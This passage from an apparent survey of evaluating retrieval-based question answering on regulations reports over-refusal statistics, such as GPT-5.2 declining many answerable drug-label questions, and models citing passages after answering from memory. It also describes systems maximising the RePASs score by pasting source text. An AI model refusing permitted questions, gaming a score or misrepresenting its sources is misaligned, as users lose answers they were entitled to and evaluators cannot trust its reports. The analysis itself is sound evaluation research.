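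normalised BERTScore = (BERTScore − 0.8) / 0.2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest citation accuracy, at 0.62, and GPT-5.2 the lowest, at 0.46. These averages are hard to interpret because a citation that named the right requirement but the wrong sub-clause earned half a point. A score of 0.62 could mean that 62% of citations were exact and the rest wrong, or that only 24% were exact and the rest earned half a point. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the search used a different embedding model for each developer's model. Hwang and Lee find the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 difficult to explain from benchmark scores, but GPT-5.2's embedding model scored only 59 on a retrieval benchmark, against 75 or 76 for the others, so the search may have caused some of its wrong citations.

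Hwang and Lee did not test how much a changed number lowers RAG-QES, but the formula suggests that the drop would be small, because BERTScore averages similarity over all the words. Suppose an answer copies a twenty-word rule exactly, except that it changes 1/30 to 1/20. If the two fractions have a similarity of 0.7 and the other nineteen words match perfectly, BERTScore is 19.7/20, or 0.985, which normalises to 0.925. With the right citation, RAG-QES is 0.96, whereas an accurate paraphrase with an average similarity of 0.93 would score only 0.83. Even if the two fractions had a similarity of zero, the false answer would score higher than the paraphrase, at 0.88. The same arithmetic applies to an answer that changes "shall" to "may", turning an obligation into an option. These similarities are illustrative, and a changed word would also slightly alter the embeddings of its neighbours.

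Entailment models are supposed to detect contradictions, but they can miss a changed number. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, often a year, in the retrieved Wikipedia passages with a false one and asked the question again. In 35 cases Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still gave the original number and cited a passage that now had a different one. An entailment model scored these claims slightly higher on average than claims that matched their passages (0.33 against 0.21), when it should have scored them far lower. Three other entailment models also did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

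A plain text search would have done much better. None of the 35 cited passages contained the number in the claim, whereas 96.5% of the passages cited for the other 373 claims did. Evaluators of regulatory answers should check that every number in a claim appears in the cited passage, and compare words such as "shall" and "may" directly, before relying on any measure of meaning. They would need to make exceptions for calculated figures such as the 33.8 square metres.

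### Sources that do not apply

A cited passage can match a claim's wording even though the rule it describes is no longer in force. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. The court discussed that law in its opinion but struck it down. An evaluator who saw only the paragraph describing the law would probably mark the claim as supported. Safety regulations carry a similar risk, for example when an amending decree quotes the wording it replaces.

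Magesh and colleagues checked by hand whether the cited sources supported each answer's claims. They call a correct answer "misgrounded" if it cites a source that does not support its main claims or does not apply, and "ungrounded" if those claims have no citation. Misgrounded and incorrect answers both count as hallucinations. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete; they reason that an answer without citations makes no false assertion about its sources. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, agreed with the original labels on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

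The rates are dated, because Magesh and colleagues ran their 202 queries between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% and Westlaw's tool on 33%. GPT-4, without search, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI, the third commercial product, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated in nearly half, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. A product may therefore have a low hallucination rate only because it seldom gives a full answer.

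### Citations attached after the fact

A cited passage can support a claim even if the system didn't use it to produce the claim. Some systems write the answer first and then search for passages that agree with it. Others have the model write the citations along with the answer, but the model may still answer from parametric knowledge and then choose a passage that fits, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. They call a citation "faithful" only if the passage was retrieved, supports the claim, and causally influenced it. This is stricter than the faithfulness score, which measures only support.

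Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+ by adding words from its answers to other passages. For example, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, citing two passages. They added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

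The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages exclude cases where the new answer no longer contained the original words. Wallat and colleagues conclude that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but the figure measures how often the model cited a passage containing planted words, not how many of its ordinary citations were post-rationalised.

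Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and, as a control, subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. For relevant but uncited passages, the planted words moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on web text. The control mattered most for passages that the answer had already cited elsewhere. The model cited 79% to 90% of these somewhere in its new answer, but it cited all of them without the planted words, so the planted words did not raise the citation rate.

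The rates may be lower than Wallat and colleagues' partly because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence. Their model had to drop its original source to cite the planted one, whereas Command-R+ could cite both. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cites the planted passage could simply be following the instruction to answer from the text, since the passage now contains the words.

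The number-swapping test by Abbas and colleagues is better evidence that models answer from memory. If every retrieved passage has a new number and the model still gives the old one, it almost certainly did not get it from the passages. The models did this in 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify, depending on the model. All six were open models with at most about 15 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current models. The four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

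Qwen2.5-7B kept to the real date more often when the false date was further from it, in 4.6% of cases when the two were 2 to 5 years apart and in 16.3% when they were at least 120 years apart. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer, reporting both the number in the passage and the one it remembered, and objecting that the source seemed wrong.

Where the model got a claim may not matter to someone reading a single answer, provided that the cited article supports the claim and is still in force. It matters more to an auditor deciding whether to approve a system. A model that learned the 1/30 threshold in training could answer from memory for years and pass every citation check. If an amendment then changed the threshold to 1/25, the model might still answer 1/30 and cite the amended article, and the auditor could not have predicted this error from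 the model's earlier citation scores.

An auditor can test whether a system answers from memory by changing numbers in a copy of the index and counting how often the old ones reappear in answers. The auditor has to change each number everywhere it occurs, which for a regulatory threshold may include annexes and guidance. Abbas and colleagues initially left the original numbers in passage titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

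This test measures the system as a whole and cannot identify which live answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues tried to build a detector for such answers, but even at its best more than half of its warnings were false. Wallat and colleagues suggest having systems list "model memory" as a source for claims drawn from it, though a model would first have to detect when it was relying on memory.

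## Contradictions and omitted obligations

Suppose a fire rule requires employers to inspect each extinguisher every month, have it serviced every year, and provide a replacement while it is away for servicing. A manager asks what the company must do about its extinguishers. The system answers, "You must inspect each extinguisher every month," and cites the right paragraph. Faithfulness, citation precision and citation recall are all 1.0, but a manager who relies on this answer will neglect the other two duties.

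| Error | Example | What the passages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | "Keep the service records for five years." | Nothing about records |
| Contradiction | "Have each extinguisher serviced every two years." | A yearly interval |
| Omission | No mention of a replacement | A duty to provide one |

An unsupported claim may still be true, but a claim that contradicts the passage is false if the passage is accurate and in force. The faithfulness score penalizes both equally. It ignores omissions because the grader checks only the claims in the answer, and finding an omission requires a list of what the answer should contain. Users are also likely to miss omissions, because they can look up an interval that the answer gets wrong but have no reason to look up a duty they have never heard of.

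Whether something counts as an omission also depends on the question. If the manager had asked only how often to inspect the extinguishers, the one-sentence answer would have been complete.

### ObliQA and RePASs

Gokhan and colleagues designed a score that penalises all three errors. They built it for ObliQA, their set of questions on Abu Dhabi's financial regulations, which span 40 documents and about 640,000 words. GPT-4-turbo wrote the questions from selected passages, and an entailment model then discarded passages that did not fit. Experts who checked a small sample accepted all the questions but considered only 86% of the passages relevant.

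ObliQA has no reference answers, so the score, called RePASs (Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score), compares each answer with the retrieved passages. It has three parts:

- **Entailment (E).** An entailment model estimates the probability that each passage sentence implies a given answer sentence, and keeps the highest. E is the average over all the answer sentences.
- **Contradiction (C).** The calculation is the same, but with the probability that a passage sentence contradicts the answer sentence.
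- **Obligation coverage (OC).** A classifier picks out the passage sentences that state obligations. An obligation counts as covered if some answer sentence implies it with a probability above 0.7. OC is the share of obligations covered.

The parts combine as

RePASs = (E − C + OC + 1) / 3

The score is the average of E, 1 − C and OC, so being supported, avoiding contradictions and covering the obligations each contribute up to a third of it. The table applies the formula to the extinguisher rule, assuming the entailment model makes no mistakes.

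| Answer | E | C | OC | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three duties | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Monthly inspection only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| All three duties, but servicing "every two years" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "The documents do not settle this question." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The abstention gets 0.33 because it contradicts nothing. More surprisingly, the answer with two missing duties scores higher than the answer with one wrong interval. Omitting a duty lowers only OC, which reduces the score by 0.11 here, while misstating one also lowers E and raises C, which reduces it by 0.33. A false interval may deserve a heavier penalty than an omission, but a manager who followed each answer exactly would neglect two duties with the incomplete answer and one with the answer that gives the wrong interval.

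Coverage also depends on which sentence must imply the other. An obligation to inspect the extinguishers monthly implies the answer "inspect the extinguishers", but that answer doesn't imply the full obligation because it omits the interval. In their description, Gokhan and colleagues require the answer to imply the obligation, which is the stricter and better test. Their formula is less clear because it lists the two sentences in the same order as the entailment part, where the passage must imply the answer. Anyone implementing the score should check the direction, because the wrong one would give full credit to answers that omit intervals and conditions.

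### Experts and GPT-4

Experts at the Abu Dhabi regulator supplied genuine questions with the relevant obligations and their own answers. These answers scored

(0.837 − 0.260 + 1.000 + 1) / 3 = 0.859

GPT-4-turbo, answering ObliQA questions from passages found mainly by keyword search, scored

(0.320 − 0.131 + 0.222 + 1) / 3 = 0.470

GPT-4-turbo's score is only 0.14 above what an answer with no content would get. The comparison with the experts is not entirely fair, because their answers had to cover obligations already selected as relevant to the question, while GPT-4-turbo's had to cover every obligation in the passages the search returned. OC measures omissions from those passages, which may differ from omissions from the law. If the search had also returned a rule on fire doors, the ideal answer about extinguishers would lose marks for not mentioning doors. If the search had missed the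 replacement rule, an answer would lose no marks for leaving it out.

The experts' contradiction score was twice GPT-4-turbo's. The experts are unlikely to have contradicted their own rulebook that often, so the entailment model probably flagged contradictions that did not exist. *MST-R* (Malviya, Dhingra and Singh, 2024) reports similar errors between provisions of the regulations. In one case, a larger entailment model gave a probability of at least 0.5 that two provisions on foreign fund managers contradicted each other. One requires such managers to comply with a chapter of the rules, and the other requires managers under that chapter to be regulated or registered elsewhere, so a manager can satisfy both.

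The formula makes these false alarms more damaging because C keeps the highest probability for each answer sentence. Suppose the model wrongly labels 1% of sentence pairs as contradictions, and its mistakes are independent. An answer sentence compared with 50 passage sentences then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm. This chance increases with passage length, even if the answer stays the same.

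Gokhan and colleagues take the high score of the experts' answers as a sign that RePASs matches expert judgement, and suggest 0.859 as a rough upper limit for automated systems. But a useful metric must also score bad answers low, and testing RePASs only on good answers cannot show whether it does.

### Copying the passages

In a competition at a 2025 workshop on regulatory language processing, teams built systems to answer ObliQA questions, and RePASs scored the answers. Malviya and colleagues topped the leaderboard with their search system. They also tried pasting the retrieved passages together as the answer instead of writing one. The last column below shows scores out of 4 from an LLM judge given the question and the answer.

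| Method | E | C | OC | RePASs | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B writes an answer | 0.215 | 0.091 | 0.129 | 0.41 | 3.91 |
| Passages run together as one line | 0.715 | 0.098 | 0.786 | 0.80 | Not reported |
| Passages pasted together | 0.986 | 0.076 | 0.932 | 0.947 | 2.82 |

The pasted passages scored well above the supposed upper limit. Even removing the sentence breaks, which turned each answer into a single sentence, left a score of 0.80.

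Another team in the competition also scored 0.947, by pasting together only the sentences that RePASs' own classifier had identified as obligations. The team's system for producing readable answers scored only 0.639, even though it was designed to maximise the score. It wrote several drafts, kept the one with the best RePASs, and then revised it to remove contradictions and cover more obligations.

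*RAGulator* (Aushev, Kratkov et al., 2025) reports the same result on a different set of ObliQA questions. Copying a passage unchanged scored 0.95, while answers written by Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.49 and 0.70, depending only on how the program chose the model's words. The 0.70 came from beam search, which develops several possible continuations and keeps the most probable.

Malviya and colleagues prove that copying the passages gets the maximum score, assuming that a sentence implies itself and that sentences in the regulations don't contradict one another when read in context. Each copied sentence then has perfect support and nothing contradicts it, and the answer covers every obligation in the passages. RePASs is therefore 1, which a well-written answer can at best match.

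RePASs scores an answer against the retrieved passages without using the question. If the search returned a rule about fire extinguishers, the same answer would get the same score whether the user had asked about inspection intervals, replacements or parking. The score also has no penalty for length, so an answer can include every obligation in the passages without losing marks for irrelevant ones.

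Comparing one sentence at a time also favours copying, because a sentence that combines two rules, such as "inspect monthly and service yearly", isn't implied by either rule alone. Malviya and colleagues changed the calculation to compare groups of four sentences. Llama's entailment score rose from 0.215 to 0.362, its contradiction score fell from 0.091 to 0.029, and its overall score rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The original calculation had therefore penalised some answers for combining information, even though that is the main reason to have a language model write them.

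The LLM judge scored Llama's answers more than a point higher, but this does not prove that they were better. The judge did not have the passages, so it could easily have rewarded a fluent answer with a wrong threshold. Its scores reflect how helpful the answers seemed, unlike RePASs, which measures how closely they resembled the source.

### Answering without the passages

A system can also get a respectable RePASs without any documents. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models ObliQA questions with and without retrieved passages, and graded both sets of answers against the passages.

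| Model | Passages given? | E | C | OC | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Teuken-7B | No | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B | Yes | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

Retrieval raised the score by only 0.011 for each model. Deußer and colleagues read the answers written without passages and found plausible prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. These answers were vague, so they contained little for a passage to contradict. The passages could also support general statements, since E requires only one matching sentence. With the passages, Qwen's coverage rose by 0.132, but its contradiction score rose by 0.108, which cancelled most of the gain.

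Qwen's entailment score was 0.883 when it answered from memory, higher than the scores of the regulator's experts (0.837) and far higher than that of GPT-4-turbo with passages (0.320). Both studies name the same small entailment model, but the gap is too wide to be a real difference in support, so they probably calculated the scores differently. If so, RePASs figures from different papers are not comparable, and the gain from retrieval might be larger under Gokhan and colleagues' version.

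Deußer and colleagues tested five models, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B had the highest overall score (RePASs), at 0.735. When all five used the same basic prompt, it also had the lowest entailment score (0.693) and the highest contradiction score (0.365). It ranked first because it listed nearly everything in the passages, which gave it a coverage score of 0.877. Someone who saw only the overall score might choose the system whose answers had the least support.

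The separate parts are more useful. With three short example answers added to the prompt, Teuken's coverage fell from 0.332 to 0.259, and that of Gemma-2-2B, another small model, fell from 0.167 to 0.128. The models appear to have copied the examples' length and so left out obligations. An organisation that adds short sample answers to its prompt to make the output readable could cause the same omissions without any change in faithfulness.

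### Repairing the score

One possible repair is to change how the parts combine. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tests systems on questions about the EU's AI Act, uses a geometric mean because a single failure can make an answer unusable. For RePASs this would be

(E × (1 − C) × OC)^(1/3)

An answer that scores zero on all three parts would now get 0 instead of 0.33. Qwen's score, calculated from the averages in the previous table, is 0.52 without passages and 0.60 with them, so the benefit of retrieval grows from 0.01 to 0.09. But the pasted passages still score 0.947 because they do well on every part, and copying would still score highest under any formula that rewards only these three parts.

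A better list of obligations would also help to check whether an answer covers the right duties. The AI Act test has a set of correctness criteria for each question, and an LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each one. For the extinguisher question, the criteria could be the three duties with their intervals. An answer that omitted replacement would fail that criterion even if the search had missed the rule, and it would lose nothing for ignoring fire doors. Someone who knows the regulations has to write the criteria, so this method takes much more work than RePASs.

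An answer made of pasted passages could still meet all the criteria, so the score also needs a penalty for irrelevant material. An evaluator could measure the share of the answer that is relevant, or set a length limit. The limit must leave room for conditions and exceptions, or the penalty will encourage the omissions the criteria are meant to detect. A separate grounding check is still necessary because an answer can meet every criterion and still contain a false claim.

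Deußer and colleagues recommend reporting RePASs alongside the score of the same model without passages. The passages themselves, pasted in as the answer, are a second useful baseline. If a system's answers score about the same as the model's answers without passages, or well below the pasted passages, readers can learn little from the score about whether the answers are good.

### From financial rules to safety rules

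All RePASs results so far come from financial regulations, but the flaws in the formula do not depend on the subject. On fire or aviation rules, answers copied from the source passages would also score highest, and the score would still be calculated without using the question.

Obligation coverage may transfer less well. Gokhan and colleagues trained the obligation classifier on sentences from regulatory documents, using labels produced with GPT-4-turbo. In the windowless floor question, a strict classifier would find no obligations in the key sentences, because the 1/30 test is a definition and the centreline rule is a method of measurement, and neither imposes a duty by itself. It would also miss the balcony exception, which reduces a floor area. Yet the answer may decide whether the building needs sprinklers. For safety rules, the list of required content should therefore include definitions,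 thresholds, exceptions and conditions as well as sentences with "must" or "shall".

Deußer and colleagues' results on Australian legal questions, many of them about court cases, are another reason for caution. Training three models to answer from the Abu Dhabi financial rules raised coverage on those rules, but on the Australian questions it lowered Qwen's coverage from 0.377 to 0.238 and Gemma's from 0.151 to 0.013. After the training, Gemma wrote short answers in the style of a rulebook, which left out almost everything in the longer passages. The drop might be smaller for safety regulations, which are closer to financial rules than court judgments are, but an organisation should measure omissions on its own documents.

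Contradiction scores were also higher on the Australian questions, at 0.40 to 0.68 compared with 0.13 to 0.37 on ObliQA. Deußer and colleagues attribute this to long passages that include arguments the court later rejected. Safety codes could cause similar false alarms because they set different limits for different buildings or equipment, so a correct answer about a hospital might seem to contradict the rule for a warehouse.

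### SafeLLM

Another way to prevent contradictions is to stop the model from writing the answer. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, tested this on medical guidelines, where, as in safety regulations, a small change to a dose or threshold can cause harm. A language model first chooses the guideline that best fits the question. In the main method, LINES, the model then receives that guideline with numbered lines and outputs only the numbers of the relevant lines. A program shows those lines to the user unchanged.

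Ive and colleagues compared LINES with three other methods. COPY prompts the model to reproduce the relevant sentences word for word. Safety prompts it to give the smallest set of sentences that answers the question and to label each one as answering the question, adding a necessary detail or being critical for safety. In JuniorDoc, one model drafts an answer from memory and a second selects guideline sentences that support, extend or correct it. All three depend on the model to copy accurately, whereas LINES guarantees exact wording.

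The first test used 96 questions about short hospital protocols. Recall is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the system's answer, and precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer. These are the results for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Method | Average length in words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 45 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
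| LINES | 109 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| JuniorDoc | 118 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Safety | 45 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The reference answers averaged 39 words, so the LINES answers were nearly three times as long. The references also favoured extraction because the researchers built them by selecting lines from the protocols. For a second set of 50 questions, clinicians wrote the references in their own words, and the guidelines were about four times as long. Recall for LINES fell to 0.57 on this set, though some of the fall may reflect different wording rather than missing content.

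Three clinicians who co-wrote the study also compared the LINES and Safety answers with the original protocols and gave each answer one label for completeness.

| Label | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The Safety method left out something important in 16 of the 96 answers. When asked about treating pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, it gave the main treatment but omitted the stomach-protecting drug that goes with it, the advice on side effects and the cardiology follow-up. LINES included all of these. Safety's answers were "very relevant" more often than those from LINES (85% against 70%), so a test of relevance alone would have favoured the method with more major omissions.

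The figure of zero major omissions for LINES may be too low. With 96 questions, a true rate of about 3% could still produce no cases. The clinicians also rated four of the LINES answers irrelevant, and an irrelevant answer presumably leaves out what the user needed. Each answer had only one completeness label, so an answer that both added the wrong material and omitted the right material could be recorded only as an addition. If all four irrelevant answers had major omissions, the rate would be about 4%. The clinicians all agreed on completeness for only six of the twelve questions that they all rated, although most disagreements were between neighbouring labels.

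A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the two methods use opposite instructions about how much text to select. LINES is described as choosing a minimal set of lines, but under its prompt the model must select the "MAXIMUM number" of relevant lines and include any line it is unsure about. Under the Safety prompt, it must select the "SMALLEST" set of sentences. Ive and colleagues credit much of LINES' high recall to the selection of line numbers, but the difference in omissions may be due mostly to these instructions. A fair test would give both methods the same instruction. The study provides good evidence that asking for less text produces more omissions, but weaker evidence that line numbers prevent them.

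Including everything becomes less practical as documents grow. Ive and colleagues ran a third test on 500 questions about national guidelines averaging 5,224 words. GPT-5-mini with LINES had a recall of 0.94 but a precision of 0.15, and its answers averaged 441 words, against 28 for the references. With JuniorDoc, the same model had a recall of 0.92 with 193-word answers. Drafting from memory, as JuniorDoc does, may help the model find the right part of a long document, but it also risks biasing the search towards passages that match the draft.

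### Are verbatim answers better?

The passages that scored highest on RePASs and the extracts from LINES are both copied entirely from the source, but the evidence for LINES is much stronger. Its model selects lines to suit the question, and the clinicians judged those lines as an answer to it. The RePASs result shows only that a metric based on resemblance to the source gives copied text a high score, whether or not that text is useful.

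A system that can only quote regulations cannot change 1/30 to 1/20 or "shall" to "may", and the user can find the quoted words in the original. It can still quote the wrong rule, or quote a general rule and leave out the exception on the next line. In the hospital test, one LINES answer on discharging patients with kidney stone pain left out a criterion from a separate table about the stone's size and position. The clinicians considered this a minor omission, but in a fire code, the missing table might contain the threshold that decides the case.

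LINES would also handle the windowless floor poorly. It selects one document per question, so it could quote the 1/30 test from the fire decree or the centreline rule from the Building Act decree, but not both. Even with both quotations, the petitioner would have to work out how the rules combine and calculate the 33.8 square metres. A regulatory system would need to select lines from several documents and follow the references between them.

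A reasonable compromise is to show the quoted provisions first, then add a short explanation clearly marked as the model's own. The explanation would still need checks for support and contradiction, but its errors would be easier to spot beside the original text. The quotations automatically score 1.0 on faithfulness, so that score is uninformative for them. Evaluators should focus on whether the system chose the right provisions and whether it left out any duty, condition or exception that the question required.

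## Missing evidence and the decision not to answer

Even a system that only quotes regulations depends on its search. If the search misses Article 119, the system must either answer the petitioner anyway or abstain, by declining or by replying that the documents found do not settle the question. A system that abstains too rarely gives false answers. Abstaining when the evidence was available is called over-refusal, and it withholds a rule that the system could have given the user.

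### Three kinds of missing evidence

| What the search returned | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A filter for this year's filings matches no document. | Report that the search found nothing, and name what it covered. |
| Passages that do not bear on the question | A question about parking charges brings up rules on access for fire engines. | Report that the passages found do not address the question. |
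| Part of what is needed | Article 2 of the fire decree comes back without Article 119 of the Building Act decree. | Give the 1/30 test, and explain that the definition of floor area is missing. |

An embedding search ranks passages by their similarity to the question and returns the nearest ones, however distant they are, unless its developers set it to return nothing when no passage is close enough. When the answer is missing from the collection, the model therefore receives official text on a neighbouring subject and may treat it as evidence.

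Developers can discard passages below a minimum similarity, but the right minimum is hard to find because essential passages can match a question poorly. Suppose Article 119 has a similarity of 0.40 to the petitioner's question, while the best fire-engine passage has a similarity of 0.45 to the question about parking. Any minimum that removes the irrelevant fire-engine passage also removes the definition in Article 119. Keyword search can return nothing if no words match, but a common word such as "area" is usually enough to produce a result.

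Partial evidence is the hardest case for a model to recognise because all the text it receives is relevant. Article 2 contains the term the petitioner used, the threshold and the minimum size of an opening. The only sign that something is missing is the phrase "calculated pursuant to Article 119".

### What a good abstention contains

Korean rules require passenger cars to carry at least one fire extinguisher, according to Chae and colleagues. The requirement is in an annex, and a developer might leave the annexes out of the index because they are PDF files. Suppose a taxi firm asks a system without the annexes whether its cars need extinguishers. The system could truthfully answer "I found no requirement in the passages retrieved", but "There is no requirement" would be false, and a firm that acted on it would break the law. The retrieved passages cannot support the second answer because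 it is a claim about all the regulations in force.

A good abstention therefore covers only what the system searched, and names those documents and their date. It also gives the part of the answer that the passages support and identifies what is missing. For the windowless floor, the system could state the 1/30 test and add that the floor area comes from Article 119(1)3 of the Building Act decree, which the search did not return. This would be as honest as a bare "I cannot answer" and much more useful, because an engineer could finish the work from there.

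Tests of abstention rarely check its wording, and some count a false statement about the source as an abstention. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test on US drug labels, gives its LLM judge a worked example about who should not take potassium citrate tablets. The label lists five groups of patients. One sample answer is "The label does not clearly specify in which patients they are contraindicated." The judge must grade this as "not attempted", the same grade as "I don't know", because it does not contradict the reference answer. But the answer misstates the label, and a reader could conclude that the tablets are safe for everyone. A grader for safety rules should count it as an error.

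### Withholding a linked provision

The SearchFireSafety test set includes a direct test of partial evidence. Chae and colleagues took pairs of provisions in which one leaves a detail to the other, and had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions meant to require both. From the initial 5,091 questions, they removed badly formatted ones, 1,076 that could be answered from the first provision alone, and 58 that could not be answered even with both, leaving 3,395.

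Each model answered the questions with no documents, with both provisions, and with only the first. One option was that the answer cannot be determined, and models given documents were instructed to choose it if the documents did not contain the answer.

| Model | No documents: correct | Both provisions: correct | Both provisions: abstained | One provision: abstained | One provision: answered anyway |
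|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 13.4% | 72.1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 4.5% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 8.1% | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 5.7% | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 5.3% | 43.0% | 57.0% |

The five models scored within seven points of one another with complete evidence, but with half the evidence, HyperClovaX answered twice as often as GPT-4o. An organisation that tested only with complete evidence would have no reason to prefer one of these two over the other. All five models are now old, and current ones may abstain more reliably.

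The last column counts every definite answer as a failure, including true ones such as the centreline option. Chae and colleagues do not separate the true answers from the false, but their results without documents allow a rough estimate. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time from memory, so about 22 points of its 27.9% would be true and 6 false. The same method gives about 39 points true and 18 false for HyperClovaX. Most of these answers were probably correct but ungrounded.

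Abstention rates in real use may well be lower than those in the table, because the tested models could see "cannot be determined" among the options and had instructions on when to choose it. A petitioner's question comes with no list of options, so the model has to abstain without that prompt. Chae and colleagues also tested models on the petitioners' open questions, but their pass-or-fail grading scored an abstention the same as a false answer.

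Chae and colleagues continued the training of both Qwen3 models on a collection of legal documents. Accuracy improved with no documents and with both provisions, but both models abstained even less often when they had only one. Chae and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Further training on plain text may instead have made the models less likely to follow instructions, including the instruction to choose "cannot be determined". An organisation that trains a model on its own regulations should repeat the abstention test afterwards, because a test with complete evidence would show only the improvement.

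### How often the evidence is partial

On the petitioners' questions, keyword search placed only 23% of the relevant passages in its top ten results. Chae and colleagues' best system combined embeddings with citation links and an embedding model trained on questions about fire law. That system placed 58% in the top ten and 76% in the top fifty.

Suppose a question needs two passages, and the search has a 58% chance of finding each one, independently of the other. It then finds both 34% of the time, exactly one 49% of the time, and neither 18% of the time. These figures are rough, because the chances are unlikely to be independent in practice. They still suggest that partial evidence may be the most common result for questions that depend on two provisions.

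GPT-4o's answers to the petitioners were also worse when passages were missing. They passed the judge 59% of the time when the model had the right passages and 44% when it had the five that an ordinary embedding search returned.

### Drug labels and over-refusal

FDARxBench also tests for the opposite error. Xiong and colleagues, who include staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, built 17,223 questions from 700 prescription drug labels. Of these, 9,888 need one section of a label, 3,400 need two, and 3,935 have no answer in the label.

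A program wrote the unanswerable questions by putting a medical term into a template and checking that the term appeared nowhere in the label. A language model then reworded the questions. One example asks how to monitor BNP, a substance in the blood used to assess heart failure, in patients taking a drug called New Day. The keyword check can fail if the label covers the subject under another name, such as "high blood pressure" instead of "hypertension". An LLM filter was supposed to remove such cases. Human annotators checked ten questions, including five that the filter had approved. They accepted all five, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to estimate an error rate.

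In the main test, the model received the whole label, about 7,700 tokens on average. It had to either answer and cite passages or reply that the question was not answerable. The citation score in the table combines precision and recall against the gold passages and has a maximum of 1.0.

| Model | Correct, one section | Correct, two sections | Citation score, one / two sections | Over-refusal, one / two sections | Abstained when unanswerable |
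|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.2% | 42.7% | 0.52 / 0.46 | 11.1% / 17.4% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.6% | 46.1% | 0.52 / 0.41 | 19.7% / 30.8% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.1% | 41.7% | 0.52 / 0.38 | 20.7% / 36.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 37.2% | 0.53 / 0.38 | 16.9% / 34.1% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 25.6% | 0.46 / 0.33 | 13.3% / 17.9% | 97.8% |

Xiong and colleagues report that frontier models abstain on about 99% of unanswerable questions but over-refuse, meaning they also decline questions they could answer. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, answered nearly a quarter of the unanswerable questions, but it had the lowest over-refusal of the ten models tested and the highest accuracy on one-section questions. The citation scores are probably too low for all the models, because labels often repeat a fact in several sections and only one section counts as the gold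 passage.

For some of these models, a refusal is only weak evidence that a question is unanswerable. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.2 declined about 3,880 unanswerable questions and 3,290 answerable ones, so 46% of its refusals were wrong. That share would be higher if fewer questions were unanswerable in ordinary use, reaching about 83% if only 5% were.

Over-refusal may also explain a result that Xiong and colleagues attribute to document length. When GPT-5.2 received only the gold passages, it answered 82% of one-section questions correctly, 28 points more than with the whole label. But only the whole-label prompt included the option of replying "not answerable". GPT-5.2 used that option on 21% of the one-section questions, so over-refusal could account for up to three-quarters of the difference.

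GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the Korean questions with a missing provision, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, abstained on 99.7% of the unanswerable drug questions. The tests differ in language and subject, but the gap is probably due mainly to how the researchers built the questions. Nothing in a label that never mentions BNP resembles an answer, whereas Article 2 includes almost everything except the definition. A high score on questions like the one about BNP is therefore weak evidence that a system will notice when only part of the information it needs is missing.

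The drug test also avoids the problem of incomplete search, because a model that has the whole label can justifiably state that the label does not mention BNP, while a model with only five retrieved passages cannot. Xiong and colleagues measured search separately. Their best method placed 76% of the gold passages for one-section questions in its top five, but they did not test whether models abstained when search failed.

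### The penalty rule

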